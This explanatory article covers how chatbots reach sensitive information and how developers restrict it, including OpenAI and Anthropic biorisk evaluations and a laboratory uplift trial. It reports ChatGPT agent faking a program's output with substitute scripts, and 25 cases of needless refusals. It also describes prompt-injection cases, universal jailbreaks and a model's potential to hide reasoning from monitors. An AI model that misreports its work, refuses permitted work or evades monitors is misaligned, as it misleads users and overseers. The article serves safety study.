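# Language models and access to sensitive or dangerous information

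## How a chatbot reaches information and what can stop it

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text and then continues new text one small unit (a token) at a time. A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude is a language model with a chat interface. The earliest of these chatbots could draw on little beyond their training text and what the user typed. Current ones can also search the web, open an employer's files, read a mailbox or run commands on a computer. They can therefore reach material outside their training text, including weapons-related science, confidential contracts and restricted government documents.

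Whether a chatbot's access to information is dangerous depends on three things that people often confuse: whether the model can reach a document, whether it passes on the contents, and whether they help the person more than existing resources such as a search engine would. Researchers call this added help uplift, and measuring it properly takes an experiment with people. The first two are easier to check because a tester needs only the model.

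### Where an answer comes from

A chatbot's answer can draw on the model's weights, its context, retrieved documents and tools. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold what the model has learned. They don't record who may know what, so anyone who can query the model draws on all of them. The context is the text the model is given when it answers, which includes the question, the developer's instructions, and any files or search results. Retrieval fetches documents from the web or a private store and adds them to the context before the model answers. Tools let a model act, for instance by opening a page, running code or sending an email, and a model that takes a series of such actions is called an agent. These categories overlap because retrieved pages and the results of most tools also become part of the context.

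A model can use information in its context that it did not learn in training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed this by experiment. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. Their strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew little of the subject, as measured by harmless stand-in questions, and their general abilities did not suffer. But they could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the context, as a search tool would. These were small models answering single questions, and a larger one would presumably do more with the same information.

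Retrieval from a private store needs some preparation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020. Software cuts the documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the chunks whose numbers are closest, ranks them again more carefully and pastes the best few into the context. The model then combines these chunks with what it learned in training. The index of chunks is a second copy of the organisation's documents, and it holds no record of who may read each chunk unless the chunk carries the permissions of the file it came from.

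### One question, step by step

OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on certain immune cells. A classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks text in a forbidden category, can check the question before it reaches the model, and would let this one through.

Next, the model either requests a search or answers from its weights. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly on established facts and the fundamentals of science. Much dangerous knowledge is old and settled, so the model may answer from its weights, in which case controls on searching have no effect.

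Answering the CCR8 question does require news, so ChatGPT rewrites it as a search query, "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and sends that to a search company. After reading the results, it may send narrower queries. If the user has switched on the memory feature, a query can include details saved from earlier conversations, such as the user's city or diet. Sending a query therefore discloses a small amount of information, which controls can restrict. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, queries from business and university customers go to Microsoft's Bing without account names, device identifiers or internet addresses. This hides who is asking, but Bing still receives the text of the query, including the name of a secret project if the query contains one.

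The software then fetches pages. A developer can list the sites that Claude may or may not use and cap the number of searches. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a companion tool that opens whole pages, but only at addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in earlier search results, and never one that the model has composed itself. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a stricter setting, which keeps ChatGPT off the live web and lets it search only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or stored.

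The text of the results now goes into the model's context. The basic version of Anthropic's tool includes all of it. In newer versions, Claude first writes and runs a short program that keeps the relevant parts, mainly to reduce processing. With a private store, the last chance to withhold a document from the model is just before the text enters the context. Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant uses permission filtering, which removes every document the user may not open from the search results.

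Finally, the model writes its answer. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, takes effect at this point, and another classifier can read the answer before or while the user sees it. Citations let the user check the answer against its sources, though they block nothing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filters on questions and answers work only while the developer keeps the weights on its own machines. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without those filters.

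### Four kinds of sensitive information

The right control depends on the information. Some dangerous information is already public, such as published research on how viruses spread. Access control (software-enforced rules about who may read or change which data) can't restrict a journal article that anyone may read. The remaining options are to limit what the model learns or what it will say. These limits can also keep answers from students and doctors, who ask about the same viruses. Researchers have built large tests of needless refusal, and *ConceptGuard* (2026), a study of how to remove knowledge selectively, mentions one with 80,000 prompts. Trusted access is meant to reduce this problem by giving vetted users answers that others cannot get.

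Information private to an organisation has an owner and usually a list of who may open it. Software can check that list before the model reads anything. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "protected knowledge" as stored content that may support an answer but that the answer must not reveal beyond what a policy permits. This is harder to enforce, because once a passage is in the context, how much of it the answer reveals depends on the model and on whatever checks the answer. Withholding from the model any passage the user may not read is cruder but much safer.

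Controlling who can open a file does less to protect personal information. A personnel officer may be allowed to read an employee's home address but not to send it to a stranger, and facts that are harmless separately can identify someone when a system combines them. Useful controls therefore limit what information the system releases and in what combination. They include removing names, asking the user to confirm before anything goes to a third party, and differential privacy, a mathematical technique that adds enough randomness to hide any one person's record. Xu and colleagues note that such controls commonly make the system slower or its answers less useful.

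Governments restrict classified information by law to people with a clearance and a need to know. A filter that works nearly every time is poorly suited to protecting it, since one disclosure may be a crime. The documents therefore usually stay on closed networks, and a model that reads them has to run there too. The closed network still has to keep users' files separate, because two people with the same clearance may need to know different things. Some information, such as a weapon design, can be both classified and dangerous, and then it needs protection for both reasons.

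### Refusing and being unable

Access control limits what a model can read, while refusal training and classifiers act on what it outputs. If software never places a file in the context, and the file was not in the training text, the model cannot reveal its contents however the question is phrased. Refusal training gives no such assurance because it changes the model's behaviour without reliably removing knowledge. To measure what a model could do, developers test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

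Access control cannot restrict the knowledge stored in a model's weights, so researchers have looked for ways to make the model itself unable to provide dangerous information. One is to filter the training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering, and that unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also discards good material. Another is unlearning, which alters a finished model to erase a subject. According to *ConceptGuard*, it is contested whether unlearning works better than refusal training, since hostile prompts can get past refusal training but further training can largely undo the effect of RMU, a common unlearning method. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a third method, which moves hazardous knowledge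 into separable parts of a model that the developer then removes. This removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as the best unlearning methods and left general ability intact, though the model also lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. This is strong protection against changes to the weights, but none of the defences the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with information supplied in the context. Filtering therefore only partly keeps a chatbot from dangerous science that is already public, because a search tool can supply what the training left out. A chatbot can be completely unable to reach a private file, provided that someone has set the permissions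 correctly.

### Who causes the trouble

Most public discussion is about users who want forbidden material. Refusal training, classifiers and access control all make it harder for them to get it.

A model may also go beyond its task when nobody has asked for anything improper. To finish a job, an agent may open files or use passwords that its user never meant it to touch. A classifier that looks for forbidden topics is unlikely to catch this because the request was innocent, so prevention depends on which actions the tools permit.

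An outsider may also plant instructions in a page, email or file that a model reads. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model mistakes the planted text for instructions from its user, who is usually the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party who is "not the user nor the AI".

Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose software tells a model to score a CV and then pastes in the CV. If the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application, the model may do so. Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers fixed it by marking user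 input as data, which the database then never executes. A language model has no such division because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to favour its real instructions or by marking outside text as such, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever remove it.

Attacks have also become more plausible. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses as its main example an email that outside researchers reported to the company in 2025. The email posed as routine personnel business and was meant to extract an employee's name and address. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Programs that screen incoming text usually miss attacks like this, since spotting one is about as hard as spotting a lie. OpenAI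 says most of the attacks it knows of fail because its training leads the model to refuse. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out any attacks the company didn't notice.

Researchers have put much less work into keeping bad material out. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on attacks, 42 of which describe attacks that begin by planting content before retrieval. Only four of the 56 papers on defences describe defences that begin at that stage. These counts don't measure how often real attackers plant content.

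### The confused deputy

Prompt injection does the most harm when the model has its user's permissions. Security researchers called this the confused deputy problem long before chatbots existed. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the billing records were lost.

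The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to express whose authority it was using for a given task. It contained no error in the ordinary sense. Hardy argued for using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. Whoever asks for the work hands over the token, so a user who has no right to the billing file has no token to hand over for it.

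An email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to read the whole mailbox because its user is. A stranger who sends a message has no access to the mailbox, but if the assistant mistakes the message for an instruction, it carries out the stranger's request with the user's authority. Permission filtering does not help, because the user is entitled to open every file the assistant opens. The breach happens when the data leaves, which is called data exfiltration. The problem Hardy described in 1988 had a clean technical solution, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on the model's judgement.

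Such a limit can apply to outgoing data. When ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, a check called Safe Url is designed to detect this and either show the user the data and ask for confirmation or block the transfer. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stricter, optional setting that switches off live browsing, agents and several other features by fixed rule. It switches off browsing because a request for a web page can carry data to whoever runs the site, which is also why Anthropic's tool refuses addresses that the model has composed. OpenAI's help page on offline search states that stored pages can still contain malicious instructions. Such a page could therefore distort an answer even when it cannot send data out.

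Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these attacks, approves of Lockdown Mode because its rules do not rely on an AI system that a clever attacker could also fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not give robust protection against a determined attacker. David C quotes an exchange in which Willison and another developer arrived at a stricter rule, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. That would stop the attack but also prevent much of what people want an email assistant to do, so some designs that enforce permissions outside the model instead try to track where each piece of data came from.

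## What OpenAI's web-browsing models found on biological weapons

Much of the science relevant to biological weapons is in published papers, which permissions cannot protect. A browsing model could find and piece together that science for someone who could not have done so alone. OpenAI tested for this before releasing two products in 2025. Deep research, released in February, is an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. ChatGPT agent followed in July and added a browser in which it can click and type, a terminal for running code, and access to a user's files through services such as Google Drive.

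### Deep research

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives results for two versions of the model. One was released to the public. The other, used only for research, lacks the safety training that OpenAI added for release, so it is close to a helpful-only model.

One test used long-form questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. The research version scored above 20% on every stage without using the web. The released version refused, and scored 0% on all the physical steps. The model evidently had some of this knowledge in its weights, and refusal training kept it from users, which cutting off web access would not have done.

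The released version gave much more help with virology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplied 350 multiple-choice questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. With browsing, the research version got 62% right and the released version 55%, compared with a human average of 40%. Safety training probably made little difference here because virologists ask such questions every day, and someone with bad intentions would word them the same way.

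OpenAI says browsing helped on the virology questions because the model found useful information online. On the other biology tests, the measured effect was small. The released model correctly answered 28% of questions about faulty laboratory protocols with browsing and 27% without, while the median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%. Browsing added four points on questions about tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work or knowing others who do it, and three points on a published multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. A web search helps little when the model already knows the textbook answer or when nobody has written the answer down, and these tests probably contained many questions of both kinds.

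Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does life-science work for national security, also tried the research version on 31 scenarios for designing new threats. They found it better than o1, an earlier OpenAI model, at connecting scattered sources, but it never produced an idea that was both new and technically feasible. OpenAI rated the model Medium for biological risk, meaning it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI also said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would raise the rating to High.

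The same card covers personal information, since an agent built to gather sources can combine someone's address, relatives and interests from separate websites into a profile. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address even if it is online, and it added a blocklist for deep research. It then scored how well the model followed its personal-data rules, with 1.0 as a perfect score. The model scored 0.96 with safeguards and 0.69 without them on 55 examples handwritten by staff, and 0.98 with safeguards and 0.78 without them on 200 machine-generated prompts. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the training and the blocklist, so it is unclear which did more.

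### When the model looks up the answers

Browsing also made the tests less trustworthy. A test of problem-solving should show what the model can work out, but a model with web access may find the published solution instead. OpenAI calls this contamination. Developers used to prevent it by keeping test questions out of the training text, but with a browsing model, the answers must not be anywhere on the public web.

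OpenAI's hacking tests show how large the effect can be. They used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Players often publish accounts of how they did it. With 12 attempts at each university-level challenge, the released version of deep research solved 55% without browsing and 91% with it, an apparent gain of 36 percentage points.

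OpenAI found that in many attempts the model had taken a crucial step, or the flag itself, from a published write-up of the same challenge. Excluding those attempts lowered the single-try success rate from 62.9% to 59.1% on high-school challenges, from 56.8% to 39% on university-level ones, and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. The adjusted rates were within the margin of error of the results without browsing, so web access had probably not made the model better at hacking. The correction is rough because the excluded attempts were not a random sample and some challenges had fewer than 12 attempts left.

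In a biology test, a model that finds the right paper has shown a real ability, because a person planning an attack would use it to look things up. This holds only if the paper is not the answer key to the test. The virology questions met that condition because they had never been online. The protocol questions met it less well because OpenAI had adapted them from a published set. OpenAI had reported a score of 43% on them for its o3 model, but later lowered it after removing more contamination. To address the problem, OpenAI blocks sites that carry answers and writes new questions that it never publishes.

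### ChatGPT agent

By July 2025, OpenAI's standard biology tests showed little change from one model to the next. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a helpful-only version of the agent with browsing did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored higher than any other model on the protocol questions, but below the median expert.

SecureBio tested the helpful-only agent on ten questions where browsing was most likely to help. The questions came from its World-Class Biology test, which consists of problems that only a small number of scientists could solve. SecureBio picked ones that depend on a thorough literature search, for instance because the answer is in a single publication, and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs.

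With only ten questions, a model with a 15% chance on each, which is o3's average, would get four or more right about one time in 20. Choosing questions that o3 tended to fail also biases the comparison against o3. But SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in the same way, and the agent failed on those just as o3 had. That makes it more likely that the gain on the literature questions came from searching.

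Two SecureBio virologists then questioned the agent for about ten hours. They found its citations and web addresses more accurate than those of earlier models, which made information in obscure publications easier to reach. It could also provide background, experimental design and practical help in response to a single request, where earlier models needed several. SecureBio judged that the ability to retrieve and analyse many sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

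The model's performance on longer tasks was uneven. It partly completed a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen by bypassing an established control, and it avoided an error that had stopped earlier models. But when it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's. A user without the expertise to notice would have relied on invented results.

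OpenAI separately invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It came close to a specialist on questions of knowledge, and they thought it could do days of research in minutes. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields most, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. But the agent also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The experts were most concerned about a resourceful novice willing to persist through such failures.

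OpenAI also tried to measure uplift by giving non-biologists two one-hour quizzes on producing a biological agent. Each participant took one quiz with a search engine and other ordinary resources, and the other with the safeguarded version of ChatGPT agent available. On abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without and 36.9% with. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and found none. The results make an effect of that size unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one. Quiz scores are also weak evidence of whether someone could do the work in a laboratory, and testing that requires a laboratory trial.

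### Why OpenAI treated the launch as High

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High.

OpenAI had been preparing for this step. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to reach the High level soon. Earlier models were already close to the threshold, and ChatGPT agent was somewhat better. OpenAI argued that recent improvements might each look minor but could together push a model past the threshold. A company that waits for a dramatic jump in a single release could therefore miss the crossing. Definitive evidence would also be hard to collect, because it would be unethical to ask novices to try to make a weapon.

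Anthropic had reasoned similarly when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. It said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. Under this approach, doubt about a model's safety is enough to require protections.

Precaution has drawbacks. Biologists hired to attack the agent's safeguards also flagged 25 cases in which it had been needlessly cautious about harmless biology. A precautionary rating is also less informative than one based on measurement, because High could mean that a model is dangerous or that nobody has shown it to be safe. The rating did not delay the release, but it required OpenAI to put in place safeguards that the company judged sufficient.

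### The safeguards and how much they caught

OpenAI's safeguards assume that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, a conclusion the company reached after working through the steps of an attack with outside specialists. On this view, a single leaked answer matters less than a reliable way of getting many. OpenAI cites the novice quizzes as a reason to think that users could not extract much dangerous material bit by bit, but each quiz lasted an hour, so they are weak evidence about an attack that takes weeks or months.

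As the first safeguard, OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help with dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or a weapon. The model may still give general scientific explanations. On difficult prompts from red teamers (people hired to attack a system) with PhDs relevant to biosafety, it gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, an earlier model without a High rating. On risky prompts resembling real traffic, it did so 96.9% of the time. These results are for training alone, and OpenAI relies on other safeguards for the remaining cases. Training was less dependable against prompt injection, where the agent resisted between 67% and 78% of attempts to extract private data through its visual browser.

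A blocklist also stops the agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity. OpenAI published no measurement of its effect. The blocklist presumably does little to limit the literature searches that impressed SecureBio, because scientific journals are not illicit sites and blocking them would defeat the purpose of a research tool.

Two classifiers then check all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the calls to outside tools and the final answer. The first is fast and decides whether the text concerns biology. In testing it caught 96% of biology-related material, and about 74% of what it flagged was about biology. Flagged text goes to a slower reasoning model, which judges whether the answer would give meaningful help with dangerous work and can block the answer. On a deliberately hard set of examples, this model caught 83.8% of the material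 it should have flagged, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to miss fewer dangerous exchanges.

The failure rates of the two safeguards, 12% for the training on the hardest prompts and 16% for the reasoning monitor, can't be reliably multiplied to give a combined rate of about 2%. They come from different sets of examples, and the failures are unlikely to be independent, since a prompt that gets past one language model may well get past another. Some of a blocked answer's content might also appear briefly in the running summary of the agent's work, though OpenAI thought such fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm.

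The last safeguard is account monitoring. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who seem to be seeking a biological weapon, and OpenAI can ban them or, in extreme cases, notify the police. To test this, the company sent two days of red-team traffic through the process. Every red teamer active on those days was queued for human review, and staff banned all the accounts. These red teamers were attacking the system intensively. A patient attacker who spread requests over several months and accounts would be harder to spot, though OpenAI says it also looks for people who use more than one account.

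### What outside testers found

Before the launch, 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs tried to get weapons-related help from the product with its safeguards in place. They made 179 submissions. They believed 110 showed unsafe behaviour and thought the other 69 were safe but worth a further look. Sixteen of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. The company says it fixed the cause of each one or decided on review that the content was allowed.

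The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It first tested o3 with an earlier set of protections. Over four rounds, it found seven attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had given the institute its policy text and the private reasoning of its monitors, so an ordinary attacker would have had more trouble finding these attacks. The company patched all seven attacks and promised to share the updated system for more testing.

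FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent and found three weaknesses, each of which FAR.AI could use to get past some layers of defence but not all. It criticised the safeguards for relying heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which it warned could be a single point of failure. It still considered such monitoring more robust than checking the final answer alone, and judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a similar way.

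All these findings come from OpenAI's own card. The company accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after the launch. It considered the risk small enough because finding one would be difficult, users who tried might lose their accounts, and a reward programme for researchers would help it learn of new attacks.

### Biological risk ratings in 2026

OpenAI still rated its leading model High in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of the laboratory skills that a novice would most need. OpenAI based the threshold for each test on the performance of human experts. Because the model refuses some questions, the company also calculates an upper bound on its score by counting every refusal as correct.

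| Test | GPT-6 Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra's virology score is almost the same as deep research's 55%, but the two tests were scored differently. In 2025, deep research chose one answer per question. Astra had to identify every true statement in a list of four to ten, with no partial credit. Human virologists averaged 22.1% under those rules. Astra passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only if its refusals, on 16 of the 60 questions, are counted as correct. OpenAI again called the rating a precaution and said that further laboratory studies might change it.

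The next level, Critical, covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests to check for this, including three new ones based on unpublished laboratory data that the model could not find online. For example, the model had to predict how changes to a well-studied human protein would affect its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, as did helpful-only versions on the tests where OpenAI reported their results. However, the thresholds are provisional and based largely on expert opinion.

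A test can leak information about its answers even when they are not on the web. In an older test that OpenAI was retiring, the model had to find the working proteins among five candidates without knowing how many worked. Some trial versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one did.

SecureBio's results for Astra were mixed. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test questions it did not refuse, the highest score SecureBio had seen on that test. On World-Class Biology, the source of the ten literature questions in 2025, it scored 61.6%, below the 67.6% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The helpful-only version gave the first answer to earn full marks on a test of evading biosecurity screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient or reliable in practice.

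Astra's safeguards were stricter than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra answered safely 99.8% of the time on the most severe biology requests and 97% on dual-use ones. In SecureBio's tests, which used a different set of requests, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. The share of harmless requests that were allowed fell from 99% to 95.3% over the same period. The 17% of SecureBio's dangerous requests that Astra didn't refuse did not necessarily produce dangerous answers, because a model can reply without giving anything useful, and SecureBio has noted that such replies vary in risk.

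OpenAI has also made the layers less alike by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompt. Some new classifiers read patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for a further check. But FAR.AI's concern about relying on the model's reasoning has become more pressing. The UK institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with that much control could in principle keep incriminating reasoning out of the text that a monitor reads. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

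Anthropic uses two similar levels, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one model released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection.

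Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 also fell below CB-2. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR noted that it depended on tests that take a lot of human work. Such tests can reveal things that multiple-choice questions miss. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent, for example, found errors that would cause months of delay. But the tests are hard to repeat for every new model, and with a panel as small as OpenAI's seven experts, the results depend heavily on a few people's judgement.

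## Whether a chatbot helps novices more than a search engine does

OpenAI and SecureBio mostly tested models without human users, and a model that answers questions correctly may not help a beginner do the work. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare two groups attempting the same tasks, one with a chatbot and one without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. Novices with language models completed the main sequence of tasks about as often as novices with only the internet. But very few people in either group completed it, so the trial does not settle whether the models helped.

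### Information that is already online

People who doubt that chatbots add to the danger often argue, with some justification, that the information is already online. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, advances in genetic sequencing have made recipes for biological agents widely available. A chatbot that only repeats a published fact gives its user only what a search engine would have given.

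The argument that a chatbot adds little to public information is weaker when the information is hard to find or use. Someone may not know which of a thousand papers matters, how two papers' results fit together, or why an experiment failed even though they followed the instructions. A chatbot provides uplift if it helps with these problems more than a search engine would.

A trial can compare a chatbot with a search engine if both groups have internet access. Both can then find the same facts by searching, so any difference beyond chance comes from what the chatbot adds. If the control group had no internet access, the chatbot's measured benefit would also include every fact that a search could have supplied.

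In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long path to an attack. An attacker would still need materials and experiments that work. Better information may therefore raise the chance of a successful attack only slightly, even if a chatbot is better than a search engine at providing it.

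### Earlier trials on paper

The first human studies asked people to write plans or answer questions. In 2024, RAND had small teams plan a biological attack over several weeks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference. Teams using one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams using another scored slightly higher. The participants used the public versions of the models, whose refusals hindered them, so the study measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

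OpenAI's study of the same year, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group used the internet alone, and the other half could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

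A trial reported in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, found a larger effect. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The groups were small, and a plan's score does not measure how likely the plan would be to work. The result still contributed to Anthropic's precautions for Opus 4.

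None of these studies involved laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found only a few studies that did, and those had at most ten participants or covered short tasks.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the new trial from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them safety training but no technical guidance. Each task came with a goal, and participants had to work out how to reach it and which of the materials in stock to use. They could try as often as they liked, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced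 them.

The five tasks stood in for the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a sample of RNA. The researchers kept the tasks separate so that their products did not add up to anything dangerous. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, and the main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

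The model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, including with requests a public product would block. The internet group had search engines, scientific databases, textbooks and video sites, and could read forums but not post on them. Researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, so the comparison was with conventional search. They also blocked email and messaging, so the results do not show whether a chatbot is better than asking an experienced friend, which a novice could do outside a trial.

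### Nine people out of 153

Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence. With two more successes, the model group would have had the higher completion rate.

With counts this small, chance can produce large differences between groups. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Given five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, or 17% of its members, for a significant difference under the researchers' own test. Ten successes, about double the internet group's rate, would not have been enough, so the trial could have missed a benefit of that size.

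The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% in the model group (about 31). Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% (about nine people) and 27% (about 21). A trial of this size could have detected gaps like those, but the tasks were much harder than they had seemed in pilot tests.

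More people succeeded at the individual tasks. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Task | Internet only (of 76) | With language models (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 59 | 63 |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks, but only the cell task came close to statistical significance. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in their favour about 6% of the time. The gap was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with 51 of 64 succeeding in the model group and 40 of 64 in the internet group. That comparison may be biased because it leaves out people who stopped coming, perhaps for reasons connected with their group. The researchers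 also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. The analysis used results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and accounted for differences in participants' overall skill. They estimated that novices with language models succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as those without (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). If 10 in every 100 novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14 would complete it with the internet and a model (interval 7 to 26). The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the interval is also consistent with no benefit or with a lower success rate for novices who use a model.

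The model group also got further through the tasks it did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps a larger share of the model group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who keeps going with a task counts towards each step along the way.

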